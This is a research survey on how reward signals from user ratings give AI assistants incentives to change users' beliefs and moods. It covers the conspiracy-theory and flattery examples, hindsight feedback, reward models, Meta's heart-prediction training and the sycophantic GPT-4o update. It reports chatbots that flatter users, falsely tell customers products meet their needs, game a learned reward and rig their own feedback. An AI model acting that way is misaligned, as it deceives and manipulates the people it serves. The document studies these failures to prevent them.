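Natural Bob and influenced Bob each also score what happens while Bob is in the other state. Natural Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, even if he later comes to enjoy them, while influenced Bob wants to see them even if he later loses interest. No policy is best by both sets of scores, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

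One could instead make $\theta$ part of an ordinary state, as the POMDP does with $m$, and write a single reward function that depends on it. This model would be enough to predict what a policy will do. It would assign −100 to showing conspiracy theories to natural Bob and 100 to showing them to influenced Bob, so a policy that maximized the sum would convert him whenever there was enough time. But it would not include natural Bob's opinion of what happens to him after the conversion.

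An appendix by Carroll and colleagues discusses two ways to read a DR-MDP: designers either must score each step by the person's state at that step or may choose whose scores to use. The first reading rests on the intuition that only the self who lives through a moment should judge it, which the appendix treats as one possible position. A DR-MDP doesn't predict behavior any better than an ordinary decision process, because once designers have chosen whose scores to use, they can always rewrite it as an ordinary process whose state contains the whole history. Its advantage is that they have to make the choice openly. The three-turn flattery example left the choice unstated by using the user's rating after the last turn, when flattery had already had its effect.

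### Three moments, three rewards

Let $\theta_t$ be the person's cognitive state just before action $a_t$, and let $H$ be the horizon. With the situations left out to keep the formulas short, three possible objectives are

$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(a_t), \qquad U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(a_t), \qquad U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(a_t)$$

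Real-time reward scores each action by the person's state at that moment. Final reward scores the whole course of events by the person's state at the end, and initial reward scores it by their state at the start.

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state. Under real-time reward, the first conspiracy theory earns −100 from natural Bob, and each later one earns 100 from influenced Bob. Over two steps, influencing him earns $-100 + 100 = 0$ and doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, influencing him earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30.

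| Steps | Do nothing (all three rewards) | Influence, real-time | Influence, final | Influence, initial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 | −200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 | −300 |

Final reward favors influence even over a single step, because Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he gives his score and the total excludes natural Bob's −100.

Each objective resembles a way of collecting ratings. Carroll and colleagues compare real-time reward to asking a user for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after every message and training on the sum. Final reward resembles a single rating of the whole conversation at its end. For initial reward, a developer would find out beforehand what the person wants, fit the scores to that, and keep them fixed while the policy trains on long simulated conversations. These matches rest on simplifying assumptions, for instance that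 the record reveals the rater's cognitive state and that everyone's state changes in the same way. (What a reward model learns from such ratings is a further question.)

Thumbs-up ratings match real-time reward less closely than they seem to, because people press the button after reading a message, when it may already have changed them. If Bob rated each message in the state it had put him in, the first conspiracy theory would earn 100 immediately, and influencing him would earn the most reward at every horizon. Each thumbs-up would then work like a final rating of a single message.

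Real-time reward has another weakness, which matters for any rater whose scores rise with their mood. In a second example from Carroll and colleagues, a person in the starting state gives 5 for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. In the other state, they give 25 for being left alone and 20 for being influenced. Over two steps, influencing the person and then leaving them alone earns $0 + 25 = 25$, while leaving them alone throughout earns 10. The policy therefore gets more reward by making the person a more generous rater, even though in both states they would rather be left alone.

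To argue that converting Bob is right if his scores are correct, a defender of real-time reward has to assume that scores can be added up over time and that a point from one Bob is worth as much as a point from the other. Carroll and colleagues point out that philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. Natural Bob also can't protect himself by exaggerating. Raising his objection from −100 to −1,000 would win him a ten-step conversation, but influenced Bob could raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

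### Judging by the person at the start

Under initial reward, a policy gains nothing by changing how the rater judges, because the verdicts are already fixed. Everitt, Carey and their colleagues suggested something similar for recommenders, which was to reward the system for what the original user would have clicked. Initial reward protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer asks what he wants, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and to lead him back to them if he loses interest by chance.

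Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the wishes of Charlie, who at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may encourage those patterns even if he would have come to question them on his own. Asking him again every few months wouldn't necessarily help, because he may repeat the same wishes if the chatbot has kept him in the same state.

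Lock-in can also build up gradually across a population. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate people who each have a personal assistant with its own model of their values. At every step, the assistant's model moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way toward the user's current values. The user's values move a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward the assistant's model and a fraction $w$ toward the values that best suit present conditions. If those conditions drift at a steady speed $v$, and one ignores random fluctuations and the influence of friends, these rules imply that users trail behind by

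$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

Without the assistant, the gap would be $v/w$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a slow assistant with $\lambda = 0.05$ makes the gap five times as large, while one with $\lambda = 0.5$ makes it only 40% larger. The model assumes this influence rather than having the assistants learn it, and it also assumes that some values suit the times best. For ratings, the model suggests that an outdated picture of what someone wants can hold them back even if nobody rewards the assistant for this.

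A policy that satisfies a person's initial preferences may have to change those preferences. In another invented case, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The assistant can get him to drink two units only by making him want three, which it can do by making him anxious about dehydration. His score then improves from −1 to 0 by his original standard, but it is −5 by his new standard because he is anxious and still missing his target.

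The initial Charlie's standard is fixed, but it applies to how much he drinks, which depends on his present state of mind. A reward computed from a transcript depends on the user's state of mind in the same way, through the user's replies. Carroll and colleagues take a similar case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a life that he then dislikes, and keeps him there. The researchers show that the result can be arbitrarily bad when measured by real-time reward.

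They define influence more broadly than the papers on control incentives do. A policy influences someone if the person's cognitive states develop differently than they would if the assistant did nothing, and an objective creates an incentive for influence if all its best policies influence the person. The definition includes side effects that contribute nothing to the reward, so it covers cases that Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific training would not address, such as a recommender that polarizes people merely by being accurate.

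### Longer and shorter horizons

The Bob example suggests keeping the horizon short, since real-time reward favored influence only from the third step. A theorem by Carroll and colleagues supports part of this idea for real-time reward in a finite model where every action has a certain outcome and the person has two possible cognitive states. The person starts in the first state and moves permanently to the second only if the assistant takes a particular action in a situation it can reach. If some policy earns a higher long-run average reward per step after the change than any policy could earn without making it, then for all sufficiently long horizons, every best policy changes the person.

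This is because the assistant loses reward once, when it changes the person, and gains reward at every step afterwards. If the change loses 100 points and then gains 1 point per step, the assistant has a net gain after a little over 100 steps. A ten-turn chat would be too short, but a year of someone's ratings might be long enough for an assistant trained on them. The theorem gives no minimum length. It also doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he recovers whenever the assistant does nothing. If his conversion were permanent, the theorem would apply, with long-run averages of 100 and 10.

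A longer horizon also makes more kinds of influence possible, because some take several messages to work. But a system that optimizes only the next step has an incentive to show clickbait, which gets a click now but is a poor choice over a longer horizon because it makes users distrust later recommendations. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. With a longer horizon, though, a recommender could learn to increase its reward by making people addicted.

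Some influence earns more reward than leaving a person alone only at intermediate horizons. In one constructed case, leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing them loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, as the benefit wears off. At a horizon of 5 steps, influence earns 4 points in total and leaving the person alone earns 5. Influence earns more at horizons from 6 (10 points to 6) to 15, but less again at 16 (15 points to 16). No single horizon can therefore exclude every kind of influence, and changing the horizon to remove one kind may introduce another.

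It isn't always clear what horizon a system has. A recommender may pick one video at a time but base each choice on the predicted length of the whole viewing session. Carroll and colleagues show that if the developer repeatedly deploys such a system and retrains its predictions on the new data, the system approaches the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find, provided the predictions are accurate enough. Jiang and colleagues' method has the same structure. It scores single messages by the reward likely to follow and updates those estimates with every deployment.

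### Rating after the consequences are known

People later discover that many of the beliefs that raised their ratings were false. Someone who wrongly believes that the assistant has booked a flight finds out at the airport, so a developer could wait until then to ask for the rating. Liang and colleagues tested a faster version, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), in which a language model simulates the consequences and the evaluator sees them before giving feedback.

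In their main setting, a chatbot advises a customer who is choosing among three products, such as televisions. The chatbot can see a table of the products' features, but the customer can't. The customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and can buy one product or none. Buying nothing is worth 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement is worth −1. Buying a product that meets the requirement is worth the price of the cheapest one that does, divided by the price paid, so paying \$2,000 when \$1,000 would have been enough is worth 0.5.

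The researchers trained chatbots in two ways. In both, a larger language model played the customers and compared pairs of conversations. With immediate feedback, it judged them right after the customer's decision. With hindsight, it judged them after being given the outcome of the purchase.

| Llama-2-7B after training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True value to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
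| Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback produced almost perfect satisfaction and very bad purchases. In one case, the chatbot told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The version trained with hindsight said that none had it.

The last row of the table matters because a simulation can be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that its errors do limited harm as long as the simulation doesn't use the conversation as input. The chatbot then can't improve the simulated outcome by describing the product more favorably. Errors in the simulation make the feedback less accurate, but they don't reward the chatbot for deceiving the customer.

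They then tested two finished chatbots, both based on Llama-3-8B, with 200 people. Each participant had a shopping task, asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return what they had bought.

| Training of the chatbot | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after | True value | Regret rate |
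|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People first rated the two chatbots almost the same, though one gave much better advice. Their ratings diverged only after they learned the facts. Real people gave these ratings, but the chatbots had been trained on feedback from simulated customers, so the experiment doesn't show what training on real people's delayed ratings would do.

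Hindsight corrects a false belief only if the outcome exposes it. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so someone who had been wrongly told that no product was suitable would never have found out. The person in the forest chat might support the road, see it built and never learn what had lived there. Advice about a quarrel is even harder to judge in hindsight. If someone doesn't apologize and their friend stays silent, they could conclude either that they were right to be angry or that they should have apologized.

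The formal model that Liang and colleagues use also gives the customer fixed preferences, which the conversation can't alter. They prove that an evaluator who sees the next $N$ steps misjudges the difference between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount and $\bar r - \underline r$ is the range of possible rewards per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a range of 1, the limit is 9 if the evaluator sees no further steps and about 0.05 if they see 50. More hindsight brings the evaluator closer to the verdict that their own preferences imply. If the assistant has changed those preferences, it brings them closer to the verdict of the changed person.

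Bob has no false belief about what the assistant did. He knows that it showed him conspiracy theories, and he is glad it did. If he is still a conspiracy theorist when someone asks him a month later, he still gives 100. In DR-MDP terms, a late rating is a final rating with a later final moment.

Waiting does help if the change wears off. Suppose the assistant acts once, Bob gives his rating after a month, and he has returned to his natural state by then with probability $q$. Influence earns $100(1-q) - 100q = 100 - 200q$ on average, while doing nothing earns 10, so influence earns more if $q$ is below 0.45. Brief enthusiasm after a compliment would usually fade too soon to meet this condition, but a lasting change of outlook would meet it. Training on delayed ratings could therefore shift a policy's incentive from causing temporary changes in people toward causing permanent ones.

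Simulated hindsight gives the evaluator more facts without a delay, so they are still in whatever mood the conversation left them in when they judge it.

Sharma and colleagues face this problem when they interpret the high thumbs-up rates of Claude conversations that risked weakening users' judgment or control. They say these rates may be evidence of a weakness in training on short-term preferences, but could also reflect a robust human desire to defer. Asking users again some months later would identify those who regretted deferring, but it wouldn't show whether the others had always wanted to defer or had become used to it.

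### Deciding which changes count

Carroll and colleagues argue that even a cleverer formula couldn't pick the right moment automatically. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores being left alone 10 and a nudge −100. Once energized, she scores them −100 and 100. The scores and transitions are the same as Bob's in the conspiracy example, but many people would want the assistant to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, and a rule that uses only scores and transitions has to treat both cases alike.

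One objection is that the example leaves out whatever makes the two cases different, and that a better model would include it. Carroll and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that anyone could elicit all the relevant information in practice. The example does seem to leave this difference out, but their main point still holds, because someone would have to decide which facts about a change make it acceptable before adding them to a model.

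Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who proposes that a person whose values change should decide using a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. For Bob, let $p$ be the weight of his natural self. Showing him conspiracy theories then scores $100 - 200p$ per step and doing nothing scores $110p - 100$, so the assistant leaves him alone only if $p$ is above about 0.65. This method requires the scores of different selves to be comparable, and someone still has to choose the weights.

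Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter test that avoids such comparisons. A policy passes if it does at least as well as an assistant that does nothing, according to the scores of every cognitive state the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, the designer picks one that no other policy can improve on by one state's scores without doing worse by another's. In their example, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both prefer either one to staying undecided, and so does the present Taylor. The assistant may therefore encourage either career. A tutor would also pass if the student is glad of the lesson both before and after it.

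The test protects Bob, whose natural self objects to the conspiracy theories, but it also leaves Diana on the couch, because her tired self objects to the nudge. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and concluded that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be very useful.

Later work tends to focus on how a change came about instead of when to collect the rating. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) deals with people whose moral judgments shift over time, and separates "legitimate" changes, which an AI should follow, from "illegitimate" ones, which it might ignore. Someone's later answers should count if they reflect well-formed preferences, but the earlier answers may be the better guide if the person has stopped considering all the information in front of them. A developer can't tell which of these happened from a rating alone, and would also need evidence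 about the person's reasons.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) want designers to govern how a person's preferences change over time, instead of looking for the right moment to measure them. The change should be coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection. That would exclude Bob's conversion more directly than any choice of moment does. But the person still has to reflect at some moment, possibly after months with the assistant. Kanwal and Tran add that asking people what they want can shape the answer. In a classic experiment, people were more favorable to a medical treatment when they read its survival rate than the equivalent death rate. A developer who surveyed participants before and after a conversation would also have to allow for the effect of the survey.

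## Reward models trained on participants' ratings

If developers train a reward model on participants' ratings and then freeze it, the model meets all three conditions for a fixed evaluator. But it still predicts the ratings of participants, some of whom were flattered or misled during their conversations.

### What the reward model learns

Suppose the developer chooses the scoring rule $f$ that minimizes the average squared error

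$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(\tau) - g(\tau, m))^2\big]$$

Two participants can produce the same record, end in different states and give different ratings, but $f$ has to give that record a single score. The score with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the ratings:

$$f(\tau) = \sum_m P(m \mid \tau)\, g(\tau, m)$$

Here $g(\tau, m)$ is the rating that a participant in state $m$ gives, and $P(m \mid \tau)$ is the share of participants in that state among those whose conversation produced the record $\tau$. This share is the belief $b(m)$ from the POMDP. Averaging the ratings accounts for it implicitly, so nobody has to calculate it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the general result for any "hidden context", meaning whatever affects ratings but is missing from the reward model's input. Long records almost never repeat,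 so a reward model has to generalize from similar ones.

The policy that produced the conversations seems to be missing from the formula. To see why, let $W(m, \tau)$ be the probability that participants start, react and reply in ways that fit the record and leave them in state $m$. The policy contributes a factor $\pi(a_t \mid \tau_t)$ for each message, and these factors are the same for every $m$, so they cancel:

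$$P(m \mid \tau) = \frac{\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid \tau_t)\; W(m, \tau)}{\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid \tau_t)\; \sum_{m'} W(m', \tau)} = \frac{W(m, \tau)}{\sum_{m'} W(m', \tau)}$$

*Belief State as an Information State* (Bacon, 2014) works through this cancellation turn by turn. A new policy changes how often each record occurs, but not what the record implies about the participant.

The cancellation fails if the policy acts on information about the participant that the record leaves out. *Optimal Control Strategies in Delayed Sharing Information Structures* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2011) studies the general problem in systems with several controllers, each of which has information the others lack. What the shared data imply about the hidden state then depends on the controllers' strategies. A similar problem arises when a chatbot remembers earlier conversations but its reward model is given only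 the current one. If the chatbot learned which users enjoy compliments and complimented only them, a compliment in the record would imply a happier user than it did when the developer collected the ratings.

The formula also assumes that $W$ stays the same. $W$ changes if the product attracts different users, or if people grow tired of a compliment they have read many times. If only some participants give ratings, $f$ describes only those participants.

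### Flattery without anyone to flatter

In the three-turn example, a participant's rating depends on how many steps the assistant solved and whether the user feels warm toward it. A reward model fitted to many such ratings would learn these scores:

| Record | Chance that the user is warm | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| No flattery | 0 | 0.80 |
| One flattering turn, then a thank-you | 0.92 | 0.88 |
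| One flattering turn, no thank-you | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| One flattering turn, closing reply not shown | 0.80 | 0.84 |

If the developer freezes this model and trains a new policy on it, flattering once earns 0.84 on average and honest work earns 0.80. This is true even if no real person takes part in the new training run and the policy writes to a stored prompt or a program that plays the user. The compliment still earns the extra 0.04 because of how compliments affected the people who supplied the ratings.

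If the reward model's input includes the closing reply, the result depends on how often the simulated user says thank you. Flattery increases the reward if the simulated user says it after more than about 54% of flattering conversations. Real users in the example do so 78% of the time, and a program that has no feelings but produces polite replies might do so every time.

### Fitting comparisons instead of ratings

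Many reward models are trained on pairs of responses in which a rater preferred one, and the averaging formula doesn't hold for these models. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the usual method ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that here amounts to how often a response beats the alternatives on average, regardless of how much better it was.

Suppose the developer pairs each conversation that contains one flattering turn with an honest conversation and records which got the higher rating. The honest conversation always gets 0.80. The flattering one gets 0.90 from a warm user and 0.60 from a neutral one, so it wins only the pairs rated by warm users, which are 80% of the total. The reward model then scores the flattering conversation $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ points higher, which looks like a strong preference, although the average ratings differ by only 0.04.

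The two methods can also disagree about which conversation is better. If the users who don't like the flattery dislike it enough to rate it 0.20, its average rating falls to 0.76, below that of honest work, but it still wins 80% of the pairs. The paper's example is a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users prefer not to read about grants for poor students. A reward model trained on comparisons learns to favor answers that omit the grants, even though the grants matter far more to the few who need them than they bother everyone else.

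Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response, so that a cautious developer can train on the low end. They tested this on data that mixed helpfulness judgments with harmlessness judgments. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, and the best cautious version did so 13% of the time. In the flattery example, the low end is 0.60 for flattery and 0.80 for honest work, so training on it would favor honest work. But this works only because some users resist flattery. If a compliment pleased everyone, its ratings would not vary, and the developer would have no sign of a problem.

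### Paying for the text or for the change

A frozen reward model rewards text that usually changes people, while a participant's own rating rewards the change itself. Suppose one user in the new training run is immune to compliments. That user would rate the flattering conversation 0.60, but the reward model, scoring it without the closing reply, would still give it 0.84. A message's gain was earlier split into a part through the person and a part through the transcript, and the part through the person is now zero. A causal graph of this training run would have no arrow from the user's mental state to the reward and (replies aside) would correctly show no control incentive, even though the policy still learns to flatter.

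The distinction matters most for messages that the original raters never saw. Suppose the policy discovers a new kind of compliment that warms every user. Participants would rate the conversation 0.90, but the frozen model was trained without ratings of such compliments and might score only the two solved steps, at 0.60. Training would then make the new compliment rarer. If the developer collects fresh ratings while the policy still uses it occasionally, and refits the model, the score rises to 0.90 and the next round of training favors the compliment. Refitting therefore restores the reward for changing people, one round late. It also lets the model stop rewarding compliments once users are sick of them, which is an advantage.

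Still, in each round, the policy trains against the current reward model and isn't rewarded for its effect on the next one. The incentive is stronger if a single system learns its reward function and maximizes it at the same time. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues point out in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) that the system then has human feedback to optimize as well. In their example, a child will adopt whatever career a parent recommends. The reward is 10 for becoming a banker if the child wants to be one, but only 1 for becoming a doctor if the child wants that. If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child gets the most reward by asking the mother.

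They call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can shift the reward function it expects to learn. If both parents are certain to give the same answer, asking either one only reveals a fact, so the process is *uninfluenceable*. An assistant that could choose when to show the thumbs buttons could similarly rig its feedback by showing them only after exchanges that went well.

Preventing a shift on average isn't enough. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays White or Black, and the program is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward for a White win with the reward for a Black win. Each reward still has a probability of one half, but the program will swap them because it is then rewarded for losing, which is much easier.

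### When a reward model stands for one state of mind

The averaging formula mixes the judgments of people in different states. Carroll and colleagues ask when a reward model instead represents the judgment of one identifiable state. Claim 2 in their appendix makes three assumptions:

1. The situation that the reward model sees is detailed enough to determine the rater's cognitive state $\theta$.
2. Situations and cognitive states change in the same way for everyone.
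3. Training covers the possible starting situations and cognitive states, and the learned reward is accurate across them.

Under these assumptions, the learned reward $\hat R(s, a, s')$ equals $\hat R_\theta(s, a, s')$ for some $\theta$, and a policy that maximizes it behaves as if the developer had modeled $\theta$ explicitly. How the developer collects ratings determines $\theta$. If people rate each step in their state at that moment, $\theta$ is $\theta_t$, which gives the real-time objective. If they rate every step from the state they end in, $\theta$ is $\theta_H$, which gives the final objective. The ratings can also come from the state they started in, or from a single state unrelated to the conversation. Carroll and colleagues give only an informal proof in this appendix and don't aim for technical precision.

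In the averaging formula, the first assumption means that $P(m \mid \tau)$ is 1 for one state and 0 for all others. The flattery example violates this assumption because the same record can leave a user feeling warm or neutral. The reward model still rewards flattery in that example, so an incentive can exist without the assumption, but the assumption is needed to say whose judgment the policy serves.

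Carroll and colleagues find the first assumption fairly plausible for "first-person" feedback, where people rate their own interaction and a long history reveals a good deal about them. They find it less plausible for "third-person" feedback, because a record of someone else's conversation reveals little about the annotator. They suggest assuming instead that every annotator starts each record in the same state and forms an opinion while reading. The policy then has a direct incentive to influence the annotator rather than the person in the conversation. They add that influencing the annotator may sometimes require influencing that person, and leave the question to future work. This could happen when the user's replies sway the annotator.

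If the assumptions fail, the reward model learns a mixture of different people in different states, which may not match any state a person could be in. Carroll and colleagues expect such a mixture to reward undesirable influence too, unless it happens to balance those states correctly, which they think is unlikely.

### Predicting hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues at Meta used a very simple participant rating, the "Love" reaction, where $g$ is 1 if the user leaves a heart and 0 otherwise. About 0.1% of messages get a heart. They trained a classifier to predict a heart from the response and up to ten turns of history, using a million examples in which hearts were oversampled to make up 10%. The classifier in practice computes the averaging formula, except that the oversampling raises its predictions without changing their order.

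Across ten versions of the chatbot not trained for hearts, the classifier's average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. Han and colleagues then trained three versions with different weights on predicted hearts, keeping the weights at 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and randomly assigned users to them.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
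|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. It was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The trained versions sounded more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The classifier was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so training on its scores could not have improved the policy's accuracy much.

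In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, presumably because satisfied users were ending their chats. The version with the highest weight said goodbye to users who typed gibberish. An accurate reward model wouldn't encourage this, because the record would show that no satisfied user was leaving. But such records must have been rare in the training data, so the classifier had to extrapolate from similar ones. This violates the third assumption in Claim 2. Flattery is a separate problem, because even a perfectly fitted reward model would reward it.

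In the live test, training on predicted hearts led users to give more hearts. This doesn't show that the chatbot changed what users felt or believed, since they may just like cheerful messages.

### A user's history or next message as the signal

Jin and colleagues give the reward model information about the individual user. A language model summarizes the user's past conversations as a "persona", which might include a preference for numbers and concrete evidence. The policy writes 64 responses to a request, the reward model uses the persona to score them, and the policy is then trained to favor the best response over the worst. The trained policy won 77.9% of comparisons on a standard instruction-following test, after a correction for length.

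The persona narrows the average to people with similar tastes. It is also an input to the policy, so the policy has no information about the user's history that the reward model lacks, and the cancellation in the formula still holds. But a persona describes lasting preferences, not the user's mood after the current message. The scores came from an existing general-purpose reward model, so the method adapts to users' histories without fitting anything to their ratings.

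In a second method, the model rewrites responses that users had complained about and learns to prefer the rewrite. The researchers discard a rewrite if the reward model scores it below the original, so the reward model's score can override the user's complaint. The complaints came from logs of people talking to ChatGPT, but the researchers replaced ChatGPT's messages with ones by a Llama model. The training data therefore no longer contained the text users had reacted to, and the policy could not have influenced them. A deployed version would update the persona from conversations with the policy itself. If the policy changed what someone asked for, it would also change the standard the reward model used to judge later responses.

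The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues reinforces the words that become more likely once the model sees the user's next message. If seeing that message changes a word's probability from $p$ to $q$, the word gets an advantage of $\ln(q/p)$, so a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 gives it about 0.41. The same model supplies both probabilities, so there is no reward model to freeze, and the evaluator changes with every update.

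In the online version, the policy answers, waits for the user's reply and updates, so the signal reflects how this user reacted rather than how users react on average. If the reply shows that a compliment won the user over or had no effect, the model can learn that immediately. This comes closer than a frozen reward model to rewarding the change in the user's mental state, but only for changes that show in the reply. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this kind of continual adaptation with simulated users.

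### Thumbs in the GPT-4o update

The best-known case of training on participants' ratings is the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which combined with the update's other changes to weaken the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

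The flattery example shows how this could happen. Suppose the assistant can add a compliment without skipping any work. The main signal deducts 0.05 for it, and the thumbs signal adds 0.24, the average gain from flattering a neutral user. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$ and the main signal $1 - w$, the compliment pays once

$$0.24\,w > 0.05\,(1 - w)$$

or when $w$ exceeds about 17%. A modest new signal can therefore reverse the policy's incentive even though the main signal still opposes flattery.

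OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. The few users who tried the new version in a live test seemed to like it, but such tests partly count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they tend to favor whatever training on those ratings has encouraged. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and paid too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT evolves.

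This account does not establish that the thumbs signal caused the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's "early assessment" was only that each change may have contributed. OpenAI published no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs signal. It also did not say how it turned thumbs into a reward, so we don't know whether it used a frozen reward model or how often it refitted one.

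There is also no evidence that the model got thumbs-up ratings by changing users' beliefs or moods. Users may have liked agreeable answers without being changed by them. To find out, OpenAI would have had to measure users' beliefs and moods before and after their conversations, and check whether the users who changed most were also the ones who pressed thumbs-up.

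## How participants' ratings differ from third-party annotations

OpenAI's live users and expert testers disagreed about the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but it is hard to say why because they had different conversations with the model. Other researchers have avoided this problem by having participants and outsiders rate the same conversations.

It isn't always obvious whether a rater is a participant or a third party. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues paid crowdworkers to chat with an assistant and choose the better of two responses at each turn. These workers, like the paid annotators who chatted with Meta's characters, are participants because they took part in the conversations they rated. Being paid may still affect how carefully they rate.

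Researchers often ask outsiders to judge a conversation as if they were the user. These raters are still third-party annotators. The instruction changes the question they answer, but it doesn't give them the user's experience of the conversation or knowledge of what the user wanted.

### The same conversations rated by both groups

In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2022), 51 users asked their own questions to 25 people acting as search assistants. The users rated their satisfaction from 0 to 4. Nine third-party annotators, in groups of three, then rated some of the same conversations from the user's point of view.

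When all three third-party annotators gave a conversation the same rating, the user agreed with them 62% of the time. When only two annotators agreed, the user's rating matched theirs in 48% of cases, the third annotator's in 37%, and neither in 15%. Much of the disagreement was about whether a good conversation deserved a 3 or a 4. If those two ratings are counted as the same, users agreed with unanimous annotators 91% of the time.

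Some users are stricter than others, so Chu and colleagues also looked at pairs of conversations that the same user had graded differently. The third-party annotators put 71% to 77% of these pairs in the same order as the user, depending on how the researchers combined the annotators' votes.

The outsiders then reconsidered the cases they had disagreed on and discussed them as a group. Their agreement with each other rose from −0.13 to 0.96, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But their agreement with the users rose only from 62% to 63%, with the top two grades merged. These figures seem to cover only the disputed conversations.

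In 33 conversations, the user's rating and the third-party annotators' rating were at least two grades apart, and in 29 of these the user gave the lower grade. Eight of those users found the answers too short to be useful, and three found them too long. Two complained that the assistant was slow to reply, which annotators can easily miss when they read a finished conversation. The assistants were humans whom nobody had trained on ratings. A policy that had learned to please its users would presumably produce the opposite pattern, with users giving the higher grades.

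Irfan, Miniota and colleagues' *Human-Robot Interaction Conversational User Enjoyment Scale (HRI CUES)* (2024) describes a study in which 25 older adults in Sweden each talked for about seven minutes with a robot that used GPT-3.5. Three researchers watched videos of the conversations, which gave them more information than a transcript would, and rated the participants' enjoyment from 1 (discomfort or frustration) to 5 (immersion or a deeper connection). The participants rated their own experience on four five-point questions.

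The correlation between the researchers' ratings and the average of the participants' answers was 0.36, which was not statistically significant. Among the individual questions, the correlation was highest (0.42) for whether talking to the robot had felt strange and lowest (0.09) for whether the conversation had been interesting. Apparently, outside observers can judge discomfort more easily than interest.

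One participant told the robot about having seen UFOs, and the robot kept asking why they believed this. The participant fidgeted, asked twice to change the subject and appealed to the researchers in the room, but afterwards gave the conversation high ratings. Irfan and colleagues suggest that this person may have wanted to please the researchers or enjoyed the novelty of talking to a robot. Another participant laughed off the robot's many mistakes and seemed to be having a good time, but gave it low ratings.

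*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) compares participants' and outsiders' ratings of conversations with more recent chatbots. Crowdworkers had 314 conversations with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, half about an emotional experience of their own and half about an encyclopedia topic, and rated each one from 1 to 5 on several qualities. For 96 of the conversations, three outsiders rated the same qualities as if they were the user. The table shows the correlations between the participants' ratings and the outsiders' average ratings.

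| Quality rated | Emotional experiences | Encyclopedia topics |
|---|---|---|
| How much the user liked the conversation | 0.14 | 0.35 |
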